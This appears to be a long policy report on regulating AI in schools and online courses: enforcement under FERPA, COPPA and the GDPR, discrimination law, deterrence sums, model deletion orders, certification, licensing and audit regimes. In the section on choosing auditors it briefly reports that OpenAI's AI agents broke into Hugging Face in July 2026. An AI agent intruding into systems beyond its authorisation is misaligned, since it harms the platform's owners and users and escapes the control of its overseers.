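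Researchers can test the live system by opening accounts with invented profiles. *Data collected through Coursera profile*, a student's blog post, describes an informal attempt with a nurse's profile. Coursera's first suggestion under courses that nurses had taken was nursing informatics, and the student found that computing courses dominated elsewhere too. But one account isn't enough to tell whether the profile caused this or whether computing courses make up much of the catalogue.

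Larger studies have used the same method on YouTube. Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts on videos with different political leanings and compared what YouTube then recommended. This allows controlled comparisons but can't show how often real people get a bad recommendation. Mozilla instead recruited more than 37,000 volunteers, who used a browser extension to report videos they regretted watching. Their reports provide evidence from real use, but the volunteers may not be typical users.

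To test whether a course platform's recommendations depend on occupation, researchers could create 100 pairs of accounts that differ only in the stated occupation. They would also need 100 pairs of identical accounts for comparison, because recommendations vary by chance and over time. If identical accounts share an average of 7.5 of their ten recommended courses, while a nurse and an engineer with the same interests share only five, occupation probably affects the recommendations, though the overlap doesn't show which account got the better list.

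The researchers can find that out by scoring the lists with Marras and colleagues' measures, which mostly need course details that platforms often show on public pages. The researchers also know each test account's history, so they can calculate familiarity without data from the company. If the nurses' lists consistently contain more expensive courses or fewer advanced ones, the platform should explain why.

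A platform's terms may forbid researchers from testing it with invented accounts. ConductAtlas reports that Coursera bans text and data mining of its content and can close an account for any reason. EU copyright law gives research organisations a right to mine material they can lawfully access, and contracts can't override that right, but it doesn't allow them to open invented accounts. A US federal court held in 2020 that breaking a website's terms for research is not in itself a computer crime, though a company might still sue for breach of contract. A platform could remove this risk by permitting good-faith tests in its terms, while limiting the number of accounts and banning the collection of other learners' data.

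## Investigations, penalties and lawsuits

A researcher who shows that a course platform offers nurses worse courses than it offers engineers can publish the result but can't fine the company. A district that finds old chats on a provider's servers can withhold part of the provider's fee. Stronger action requires a public authority or a court, and the options depend on the country, the rule, and whether the school or the company broke it.

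| Route | Who can start it | Against whom | What they must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Education, student records | A parent, or a student who is 18 or in college | School or college | A breach of FERPA | Order to comply, loss of federal money, a ban on giving a company records |
| US Department of Education, civil rights | Anyone, or the Department | School or college with federal money | Discrimination by race, sex, disability or age | Agreement to change, loss of federal money |
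| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC, often after complaints | Companies | Unfair or deceptive conduct, or a breach of COPPA | Orders on conduct, deletion of data and models, fines under COPPA |
| State attorney general | The attorney general | Mainly companies | A breach of state privacy or consumer law, or of COPPA | Fines and court orders |
| EU and UK data protection authorities | The authority, or a person whose data is involved | Schools and companies | A breach of the GDPR | Bans, deletion, fines of up to €20 million (£17.5 million in the UK) or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
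| Market surveillance authorities under the EU AI Act | The authority; anyone can complain | Providers and deployers | A breach of the Act, or a risk to health, safety or rights | Corrections, withdrawal from the market, fines |
| Equality bodies | The person affected; in some countries, the body itself | Schools, sometimes companies | Discrimination by intent or effect | An opinion, a binding decision or a court case, depending on the country |
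| Private lawsuit | The person harmed, sometimes for a group | Company or school, depending on the law | A breach and usually some harm | Damages and court orders |

Market surveillance authorities have no enforcement record on high-risk education systems, because the duties for those systems start only in December 2027. Equality bodies handle discrimination complaints, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did for Robin Pocornie. EU countries had until June 2026 to give equality bodies more independence and stronger powers to investigate, but each country still chooses whether the bodies' decisions are binding.

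### Why FERPA rarely leads to a penalty

FERPA's main sanction is the loss of federal funding, which makes up roughly a tenth of US public schools' revenue. Much of that money supports poor and disabled pupils, so a cut would hurt many of the children whose records the law protects. The Department of Education may withdraw funds only if it can't get the school to comply voluntarily, and it has apparently never done so over a privacy breach. The case normally ends once the school promises to change its practice.

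The sanction also doesn't apply to the company, because FERPA binds only schools. The Department can bar schools from sharing student records with a company for at least five years, which could ruin a small provider, but it isn't known for using that power.

Individuals can't sue to enforce FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a former student sued Gonzaga, a private university in Washington State, after its staff told the state's teacher-certification office about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. A jury awarded him more than $1 million, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation. The US Supreme Court rejected the FERPA claim by seven votes to two. It held that Congress had barred the Secretary of Education from funding institutions with a "policy or practice" of improper disclosure, but had not given students a right to sue over a particular disclosure.

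The Department can still act when an administration cares about an issue. In March 2025 it opened FERPA investigations into the education departments of California and Maine over whether schools withheld records about pupils' gender identity from parents. Those cases concern parents' access to records rather than companies' use of them.

### Edmodo and Illuminate

The FTC can act against companies directly. Edmodo ran a platform on which teachers posted assignments and messages. In May 2023 the US government accused it of collecting children's data without parents' consent, using the data for advertising, and leaving schools to do the work that COPPA requires of the company. Edmodo had stopped operating in the US during the investigation. The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay. It also required Edmodo to delete models or algorithms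 it had developed from children's data without consent from parents or authorisation from schools.

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to track attendance, grades and progress. In late December 2021, hackers used a former employee's login to break in, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Marashlian reports in *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* that they had unrestricted access for 13 days. The FTC alleged that the hackers reached the data of 10.1 million students, including health-related information, and that a supplier had warned Illuminate about weaknesses in its network almost two years before the breach.

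The states acted first. In November 2025, California, Connecticut and New York secured $5.1 million from the company, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). The breach, nearly four years earlier, had exposed sensitive information about 434,000 Californian students. The law firm F3 Law put California's share at $3.25 million, or about $7.50 for each of those students.

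The FTC proposed its own settlement with Illuminate in December 2025 and, according to Government Technology, finalised it on 5 June 2026. Illuminate must delete data it doesn't need, publish a retention schedule and run a security programme. *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, describes how the agency strengthened the limits on data after public comments. The FTC announced no fine. It usually can't impose one for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, whereas each COPPA violation can cost a company up to $53,088 (the 2025 figure). Inside Privacy reports that the proposed order would expire after ten years instead of the usual 20.

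The FTC has won larger sums under COPPA outside education. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that in 2025 the game developer Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million and Disney $10 million. It also quotes an FTC commissioner who called the agency "willing and eager" to enforce the amended children's privacy rule.

State attorneys general have brought a few other education cases. New York's attorney general settled with the College Board for $750,000 in 2024 over the sharing and sale of student data. The California Assembly's privacy committee cited that settlement in its analysis of AB 1159. Texas sued PowerSchool, which sells student record systems, in September 2025 after a breach that affected more than 880,000 Texans.

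All these cases are about how companies collected, sold or protected data. None tested whether software taught pupils badly or misjudged one group more than another, so a provider whose tutoring software moves second-language pupils on too early can learn almost nothing from them about its legal risk.

### Why California acted once in ten years

California's student privacy law took effect in January 2016. WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025) identifies the Illuminate settlement as the law's first enforcement action. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which sponsored the 2026 reform, blames the old law's design for the lack of earlier enforcement. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and the group argues that an office with limited resources can't pursue every violation. Companies also used the law's definitions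 to claim that it didn't cover them, even while pitching their products to school districts.

The sponsor wanted a right to sue, so it had reason to stress the state's failure, but its account fits the one case the state brought. Hackers had made Illuminate's security failings public, and the company clearly sold to schools. Nobody outside a company can see it build a forbidden advertising profile or train a model on pupils' essays. To find out, the attorney general would need a whistleblower, an audit or a complaint from a district, and a district that has planned its year around a product has little reason to report it.

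The reform removes the excuse based on definitions and allows private lawsuits, but it doesn't give the attorney general more staff or require companies to open their systems to inspection. Violations that leave no trace will probably remain hard to prosecute.

### European decisions on schools and their suppliers

European regulators have looked more closely at how schools use software. In September 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 after a student complained about Respondus, software that recorded students during online exams and flagged unusual behaviour. The authority fined the university, which had chosen the software, rather than the company that made it. It found that the university had not informed students properly, had no valid legal basis for processing their biometric data, and had sent data to the US without adequate safeguards.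 It also banned further biometric processing and any further transfers without such safeguards.

After a parent's complaint, Denmark's regulator ordered the town of Helsingør in July 2022 to stop using Google's Chromebooks and Workspace in its schools, because the town had not properly assessed the risks. Lessons depended on both, and the regulator suspended the ban within two months. In January 2024 it let 53 municipalities keep using the products but gave them a deadline to stop passing pupils' data to Google for purposes such as developing Google's own services. The municipalities then negotiated changes to their contract with Google. The specific demand with a deadline achieved more than the immediate ban, which schools couldn't carry out.

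Austria's data protection authority ruled in October 2025 that Microsoft had violated a pupil's right of access. The pupil had asked what data Microsoft 365 Education held, and Microsoft had referred the pupil to the school, which didn't know. The campaign group noyb brought the complaint. The authority ordered Microsoft to explain how it used the data. A company that rents software to schools therefore can't escape its own duties by calling the school the data controller.

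The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, mostly reprimands public bodies instead of fining them, because a fine would take money from public services. In 2022 it found that the Department for Education had let a company use a database of up to 28 million learners' records to check ages for gambling firms. The ICO reprimanded the department and said the breach would otherwise have merited a fine of just over £10 million. In 2024 it reprimanded a school in Essex for using facial recognition to take canteen payments without first completing an impact assessment.

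### Lawsuits by parents and pupils

Some US families have sued technology companies without waiting for a regulator. In April 2025 a group of parents sued Google in California, alleging that its school products gathered children's data without parental consent. In August 2026 four pupils in Spokane, Washington, accused Microsoft of collecting and profiting from student data, according to Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims*. Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short* reports that Microsoft has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that federal law overrides some of the claims and that the pupils had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

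If Microsoft means COPPA, a 2022 federal appeals court ruling counts against it. The court held that COPPA doesn't block state claims that match the law's own requirements. The second argument is more worrying for pupils, because a court that accepted it could leave them with less privacy in software they can't refuse than in an app they chose.

In the newest case, which concerns more than data, parents from eight states sued Google on 1 December 2026 in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are asking for an order to remove its Gemini AI from its education products and are not seeking damages, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Less than a month earlier, Google had announced that students would lose access to its search engine in class unless their school system also opted in to AI. The parents allege that Google knowingly sold schools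 defective products and used its monopoly to force AI on them, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) by Tech Justice Law, one of their legal teams.

Google replied that schools control the technology in their classrooms and that it would review the claims. The parents will probably find it easier to document the pressure on schools than to prove that Gemini harmed a particular child psychologically or educationally. Experiments show that some chatbots can reduce learning, but a court would want evidence about this product and these pupils. Three members of Congress have also asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate.

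Without waiting for either, Los Angeles switched off Google's AI summaries on school-issued devices in November. A large customer can make such a change in a day, while a class action may take years.

In the EU, a person can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that the damage must be real but needn't be serious. The UK Supreme Court made mass claims harder in 2021, when it refused to let one man claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users without showing what harm each had suffered.

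### Intent and effect in discrimination law

Discrimination law distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. European law calls these direct and indirect discrimination, and US law calls them disparate treatment and disparate impact. In Europe, software that marked girls' answers more harshly because they were girls would be direct discrimination even if no engineer had intended it. US courts usually ask whether a person or institution intended the difference in treatment.

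Most unfairness in the maths tutor would be a matter of effect. When pupils who are still learning English copy the chat's worked solutions and leave a topic too early, the tutor is applying the same rule to them as to everyone else, and it has no information about language. A claim based on effect would go roughly like this:

1. The pupils show that the rule for moving on harms a protected group. Language alone usually doesn't count, so they would have to show that the harm falls mainly on pupils of certain national or ethnic origins.
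2. The school or provider shows that the rule serves a real educational need. It might argue that mastery estimates let each pupil work at a suitable pace.
3. The pupils show that another rule would meet the need with less harm. The tutor could ignore an answer that comes straight after a worked solution, for example. (In European law this belongs to the test of whether the rule is proportionate.)

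The pupils would probably win on the third point, since the alternative is cheap and improves the estimates for everybody. A claim based on intent would almost certainly fail. Under a 1979 Supreme Court decision that US courts still apply, the pupils would have to show that the decision-maker acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Even if a district saw the gap and renewed the contract, that might not prove intent.

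The US federal government has largely stopped pursuing claims that a practice has racially discriminatory effects. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have been unable to sue over such effects under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes, so these claims depended on federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules on effects. The repeal did not change the Department of Education's separate regulation, but the order discourages its use. The Department of Education also closed seven of its 12 regional civil-rights offices in March 2025.

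Pupils still have other legal options. A 1974 federal law requires school systems to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers, and pupils can sue under it without proving intent. It may suit the second-language pupils better than Title VI did. Disability law requires reasonable modifications regardless of the school's intent, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that had made pupils prove bad faith or gross misjudgment. Some state laws also cover discriminatory effects, including a California law that applies to state-funded programmes.

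State schools and other public bodies in Britain must actively consider equality when they make decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The maker's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the police. By the same reasoning, an English state school that bought the tutor without asking for results by group could break the law even if no one had shown that a pupil was harmed.

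Correcting a bias can itself be unlawful. A provider that set a lower cutoff for one race would be treating pupils differently because of race, which European law hardly ever allows and US courts view with great suspicion. A change that applies to every pupil, such as the rule about worked solutions, is safer.

### The deterrence sum

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the maths tutor's provider serves 20 districts of 8,000 pupils each and charges $15 per pupil a year, for annual revenue of $2.4 million. It saves $200,000 a year, or $1 million over five years, by skipping security tests, data deletion and separate checks for each learner group.

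If 100 companies in the state break the law and the attorney general acts against one of them, chosen at random, every ten years, each company has a 0.5% chance of facing action within five years. The first line below uses California's share of the Illuminate settlement as the fine. The second assumes the pupils of one district win $500 each, and its 5% chance is a guess. The third assumes every district has an audit clause, has a 50% chance each year of finding the failure, and withholds a fifth of its annual fee when it does.

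| Sanction | Chance | Cost each time | Expected cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | 0.5% in five years | $3.25 million | $16,250 |
| Class action by one district's pupils | 5% in five years | $4 million | $200,000 |
| Fee withheld after an audit | 50% a year in each of 20 districts | $24,000 | $1.2 million |

The state fine cancels less than 2% of the gain. The fine alone would deter the company only if it were $200 million, or if the chance of paying it rose from 0.5% to about 31%. A $200 million fine wouldn't work against a company with revenue of $2.4 million, which would go bankrupt long before it paid. Edmodo couldn't pay even $6 million. The audit clause is the only sanction in the table that makes the neglect unprofitable, although each payment is tiny by comparison.

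A company that loses ten million records is far more likely to be investigated than one whose AI tutor quietly misjudges a few hundred pupils, so the second company's true chance is probably below 0.5%. But publicity strengthens the deterrent, because a fined company may also lose customers. Many companies also comply because their staff think they should.

California's right to correct a violation weakens the second line of enforcement. A company that receives a pupil's notice can often end the case by correcting the violation within 60 days. If that costs no more than complying from the start, waiting for a notice is cheaper. Legislators could keep the right for a first violation and withdraw it for later ones.

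### Fines, deletion and bans

A fine may not help learners if the company keeps using the data it took. The FTC therefore sometimes makes companies delete the models they built with the data as well as the data itself. It did this with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, with a children's weight-loss app from the company formerly called Weight Watchers in 2022, and later with Edmodo.

| Order | What it achieves | Where it falls short |
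|---|---|---|
| Fine | Takes money, and warns other companies | The company keeps the model; a small one may be unable to pay, and a large one may barely notice |
| Delete data | Stops future leaks and new uses | A trained model keeps what it learned |
| Delete models | Removes the product of the violation | Hard to verify; may take a useful tool from pupils |
| Stop using a product | Ends the harm at once | Schools bear the disruption, so regulators hesitate |

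The cost of deleting a model depends on what the company built. In the maths tutor, the slip and guess rates are a short list of numbers that the provider could estimate again from lawful data in an afternoon. A language model fine-tuned on pupils' chats would cost more to replace, and the provider would have to return to its previous version. If the firm that supplies the chat's model had trained its general model on those chats, it might have to discard a system worth billions. Courts and regulators would probably look for a less drastic remedy in that case, even though the violation was the same.

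Deletion also requires records of which data went into which model version. Without them, an investigator can't tell which models to destroy. Engineers can't reliably remove a few thousand conversations from a trained model without retraining it. A renamed copy would be hard to spot. An order could require the company to list every model that used the data and have an outside expert check the list. Edmodo's case provides little evidence of how well any of this works, because the company had already left the US market.

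When an AI tutor misjudges one group of pupils, an order to switch off its unit score until the provider has fixed and retested it would protect pupils' grades and let them keep using the exercises. Deletion is usually the wrong remedy in such cases because the data may be lawful.

### The case against private suits and heavy fines

Opponents of private lawsuits warn that damages can multiply. Illinois lets people sue over the misuse of fingerprints and other biometric data, and in 2023 its highest court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain sued by its workers, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The following year, Illinois limited each person to one recovery. California's $500 applies "per plaintiff, per violation". If a court counted every chat message as a violation, damages for 8,000 pupils who had each sent 100 messages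 would total $400 million.

California's legislators seem to share some of the concern. They passed SB 690 in the same session as AB 1159. SB 690 restricts certain private suits over online tracking under the state's wiretap law and applies to some pending cases, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

Business groups argued that the new right to sue over student data would stifle investment in AI learning tools, The Markup reports. Large companies can afford lawyers and insurance, but a maker of fractions software with 12 staff might leave the state, or settle a weak claim because defending it would cost more. Lawyers may also advise school districts not to measure gaps between groups of students, because plaintiffs could use the results against them. If enough districts took that advice, unfairness would be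 harder to find.

Jen King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told The Markup that a right to sue is often the only way to increase enforcement. California's record of one enforcement action in ten years supports her claim. The new law also addresses several of the objections. Pupils can sue companies but not schools, and they must show actual damages. Under the text that CalMatters reproduces, nobody can use a company's attempt to fix a problem as an admission of guilt, but the company can cite it as evidence of good faith. A small vendor that answers complaints promptly should therefore be able to avoid most suits. Nobody knows yet whether small vendors will leave anyway, because the right to sue doesn't start until January 2027.

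The size of the damages is a better-founded worry than the existence of the right to sue. A law could limit damages to one award per pupil regardless of how many messages the company misused, scale fines to turnover, and let parents seek a court order and legal fees without proving a financial loss. The last change would help most with the training ban, because a judge could order the company to stop even though a pupil may have no measurable loss. To protect schools that look for problems, the law could also bar claimants from using a district's own fairness tests against it if the district acted on what it found.

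## Choosing between guidance, certification, licensing and mandatory audits

Fines and lawsuits usually come after a product has harmed pupils or leaked their data. A ministry or legislature can also act earlier by publishing guidance, certifying products that meet a standard, licensing them (so that no school may use one without approval), or requiring audits.

| Instrument | What it compels | Who pays | How fast it adapts | How it tends to fail |
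|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and product standards | Nothing, unless a contract or another law repeats them | Schools, which have to do the checking | Months | Providers declare that they comply and nobody checks |
| Certification | Nothing while it is voluntary | The state, or providers through fees | New criteria take about a year; a certificate can go out of date with the next update | Buyers think the badge covers more than it does |
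| Licensing | Approval before any school uses the product | Providers, through fees and delay; the state, for reviewers | Slowly | Reviewers approve a product before anyone knows how it works in class |
| Mandatory audits | An examination on a fixed schedule, often with publication | Usually the company under audit | The law changes slowly, but each audit covers a recent version | Companies decide that the law doesn't apply to them, or pick a lenient auditor |

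### England's product standards

England's Department for Education published *Generative AI* (2025), its safety standards for AI products in schools, in January 2025 and updated them a year later. The standards are unusually specific for guidance. Under them, a tutoring chatbot should start with a hint or part of a step, and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should track how often pupils ask it to do the work for them and report this to teachers. Outside short role-play exercises, it should avoid a human-like name and phrases such as "I think". Providers should also test every new version for safety before release.

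The maths tutor's chat might well fail because it shows a worked solution when a pupil gives up on an explanation. Some evidence supports the preference for hints, since the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish trial largely avoided the harm the ordinary one caused. The rule against "I think" looks more like a precaution.

The 2026 update shows how quickly guidance can change. It added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, many of which reflect what students had asked for in a consultation. But Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools already in schools wouldn't yet meet them. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), a company that sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table explaining how it met each standard. Teachmate's chief executive and technology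 chief had helped the department develop the standards. The table may be accurate, but schools have to rely on the company's own account, and there is apparently no public count of compliant products.

Parliament's Education Committee has been examining AI in education since early 2026. The page for its inquiry, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, listed hearings in July, September and October but no report by early November, so the committee has apparently not reached any conclusions. *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (Jordan, 2026) reports that prominent figures in education criticised the government's guidance at the September hearing. The committee's chair, Helen Hayes, then gave her own view that schools "urgently need" an AI framework (Tes' *Helen Hayes*, 2026).

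The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that large AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. England's school standards similarly make the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring that every standard is met, including those that only the firm behind the language model can meet. A small maker of maths software, for example, would have to vouch for a model it can't inspect.

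Voluntary terms have had a slow start in the US too. The country has about 13,000 school districts. By December 2026, about two dozen had expressed interest in adding the teachers' union's privacy and safety terms to their Microsoft contracts, a company executive told Keierleber (*Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*). Anthropic has since also accepted the terms, but districts still have to ask for them.

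### Certification in Australia and England

Australia's school systems share a software assessment called Safer Technologies for Schools, which New Zealand also uses. A provider answers a long questionnaire about security, privacy and online safety and supplies evidence, and assessors send the result to the participating school authorities. The authorities fund the work, so providers mainly contribute staff time. Sharing the assessment spares schools from each repeating the same security review, which particularly helps small schools. Apparently no published evidence shows whether assessed products have fewer data breaches, and the assessment isn't designed to measure whether pupils learn.

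On 10 November 2026, England's Department for Education opened a consultation on certifying education technology, including AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special needs, and systems that hold school records. Companies would have to minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the department would run the scheme itself, and that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The providers with the least to fix will probably apply first, so a high pass rate in the first year would be weak evidence that the rest of the market meets the standards.

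England already has a narrower accreditation scheme for the filters that block harmful websites in schools. Powell, in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, reproduces a warning that this accreditation is no guarantee and doesn't cover monitoring, so schools still need to test what they use. The same problem would be worse for a tutoring chatbot. If a certificate lasted two years and the provider changed the model or its instructions every two months, pupils would eventually be using the twelfth version under a certificate based on a test of the first.

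A certifier can reduce this problem by rerunning a stored set of tests after each change. It also has to test how the product behaves instead of relying on documents, as the EDDS Institute recommends after its audits.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea used the strictest instrument: its government reviewed AI textbooks title by title, much as it does printed ones. In late 2024 it approved 76 for maths, English and computing. It had planned to make them compulsory in certain school years from March 2025, but after opposition from teachers, parents and legislators, it made them optional for the first year. About a third of schools took them up, and teachers and pupils soon complained of technical faults, errors and extra work.

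In August 2025 the National Assembly reclassified the products from textbooks to supplementary material, which schools find harder to fund. The news site Rest of World reported that the number of schools using them fell from about 4,100 in the first term to about 2,100 in the second. Publishers had invested roughly 800 billion won (about $570 million).

The government approved the software before there was evidence from classrooms, and set a national launch date that left no time for a trial. Nobody could measure how well the software taught, so the reversal doesn't show that it taught badly. Licensing also exposed every publisher to one political decision, and a company will be reluctant to pay for years of testing if a new majority can quickly remove its market.

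### How New York City employers avoided an audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked how well this worked. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents a job applicant would need. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

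The study can't show how many of the others broke the law, because the city's rules cover software only if its output largely determines the decision, for example by outweighing every other criterion. An employer whose recruiters consider the score before choosing can conclude that it is exempt without telling anyone. Publishing a bad audit carries a legal risk, and outsiders can't distinguish an employer that withholds one from an employer that is exempt. The study is nearly three years old and concerns hiring, but a later audit by New York State's comptroller supports its findings. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

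A school audit law with the same wording would fail in the same way. If it covered only software that "decides" grades, the maths district could claim an exemption because teachers approve every unit score. A legislature can close this gap by listing the uses the law covers, whether or not a person signs off on the result, and by requiring every district to make a short public filing that gives the reason for any exemption it claims. The law also needs to set a consequence for a bad audit result, because New York's law doesn't limit how biased the audited software may be.

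### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor who depends on the company for access or for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

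The best evidence on how to make auditors report honestly comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own environmental auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories then polluted less. The effect might be smaller in education, because judging a chatbot is harder than measuring smoke, but a ministry could copy all three changes cheaply.

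California's legislature passed two bills on auditors in August 2026. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that AB 1405 would create a state registry and set requirements for anyone who offers or conducts AI audits. SB 813 would have the state set rules for choosing and regulating independent organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. A law firm's list of the governor's final decisions, Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention either bill, so lawmakers who want to copy them should first check whether they became law. A registry would make it easier to find an auditor and to exclude a dishonest one, but it wouldn't by itself give any company a reason to hire one.

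### California's chatbot law and the bills in Congress

California's governor signed SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots that children use. Operators must check users' ages or apply protections for children by default, offer certain parental controls, and have procedures for users in crisis. Their chatbots may not claim to be human or simulate romance with a child. The bill that the legislature passed also requires independent child-safety audits. The law has no results yet, because most new state laws start on 1 January.

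Whether SB 1119 covers a tutor depends on how personal its chat is. California's first companion chatbot law, from 2025, defined these chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If the same definition applies, SB 1119 probably doesn't cover a tutor that only explains fractions. It would be much more likely to cover a named character that remembers a pupil's friends and asks about the weekend.

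Two bills in Congress would go further. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in 2025, would make large companies do their own assessments of the impact of software used in important decisions, including those about education, and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. The maths tutor's provider, with revenue of $2.4 million, would probably be too small to be covered. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require independent audits and let people sue. Apparently, neither bill had passed either chamber by early December 2026, and both lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Earlier versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act have failed since 2019.

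### Federal limits on state laws

Federal action doesn't currently stop US states from regulating AI in schools. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and a year later Congress had apparently not passed an override.

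The order told the drafters to exempt state laws on child safety and on states' own purchase and use of AI. That would probably protect most rules for schools, but it might not protect California's privacy rules for college students, most of whom are adults, when those rules apply to private companies. The exemption limits only the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a state child safety law.

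The US Constitution is a more immediate obstacle to requiring assessments. California's 2022 law on designing online services for children required companies to write impact assessments. A federal appeals court found that this probably violated the companies' freedom of speech because it made them give opinions on which content might harm children. Technology Law reports that in 2026 the state replaced the law with AB 2246, which drops the assessments and requires reasonable steps to prevent harm.

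A state that wants audits of learner-facing AI is less likely to lose a free-speech challenge if it asks companies for facts, such as error rates by group or proof that they deleted old chats. It can also set conditions for what its public schools buy. A free-speech claim against those conditions is harder to win because companies that object can sell elsewhere.

### The Council of Europe's plans to 2027

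The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, is working on a legal instrument specifically for AI in education. *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence systems in education* (2024), a Council of Europe study by Beth Havinga, Wayne Holmes and Jen Persson, sets out the case for it, though the study doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's official policy.

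They argue that children have to attend school, so they can't refuse its software the way an adult customer could. Existing laws address data and bias but largely ignore whether a product teaches well or takes decisions away from teachers. A product may meet the rules when a school first uses it and break them after an update, and no law requires schools to keep checking. Children who are harmed have no consistent way to complain.

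Havinga and colleagues wrote before the EU's AI Act took full shape, and they somewhat understate its coverage of education, which now includes four high-risk uses. But their central point still holds, because under the European Commission's reading most tutors fall outside those uses. They also expect common rules to help companies, since a licence from one country could be valid in all of them. They cite a survey in which almost 65% of European education technology companies had considered moving to other markets.

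A committee of 15 members appointed by governments began the drafting in January 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *First Meeting of the Committee of Experts on AI and Education* (2026), its mandate runs through 2027 and covers four things:

- a proposal for the legal instrument
- a European framework for evaluating educational technology
- guidelines on the use of education data
- a set of policy tools for teaching about AI

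By the end of 2027 there should therefore be only a proposal, which governments would still have to agree on. If it took the form of a treaty, each country would also have to ratify it. The evaluation framework could be useful sooner. If it included measures of learning, ministries and districts could use it as the shared set of indicators they now lack.

The organisation's September 2026 recommendation is a separate document about AI literacy. It asks governments to help people of all ages understand AI and its effects on society, and offers 22 guiding principles for doing so (Council of Europe). It sets no requirements for products, so AI tutors cannot be assessed against it.

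### Should a product have to prove itself first?

Some parents and teachers want schools to stop using AI until someone shows it is safe. Keierleber reports that New York City's one-year pause covers AI tools that pupils use in elementary and middle schools. The CalMatters commentary *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) calls for a moratorium until teachers have had training and the state has stronger privacy protections.

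Supporters of requiring proof before use often point to medicine. The Council of Europe study argues that educational AI is meant to change a child's developing mind, as a drug is meant to change the body, yet almost nobody tests it before use. Teachers have to rely on anecdotes and marketing. Others cite aviation, where a new aircraft needs approval before it carries passengers.

Opponents reply that trials are expensive and slow, and that the product will have changed by the time the results arrive. They also worry about pupils who go without help in the meantime. Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, makes this argument about New Mexico, where schools use AI software to screen children's reading. Renteria, in *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First*, adds that pupils will use AI for schoolwork whether or not their school bans it. Licensing school products could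 then push pupils towards general chatbots that nobody has assessed for children.

The cost objection is strongest for small companies. The 600-pupil trial described earlier could detect a difference of 9 percentage points in pass rates, but detecting a difference of 3 points would take more than 5,000 pupils. If such a trial cost $600,000, the maths tutor's provider would spend a quarter of its annual revenue on it, while a company with revenue of $60 million would spend 1%. A rule that made each company pay for its own trial would therefore protect large companies from competition.

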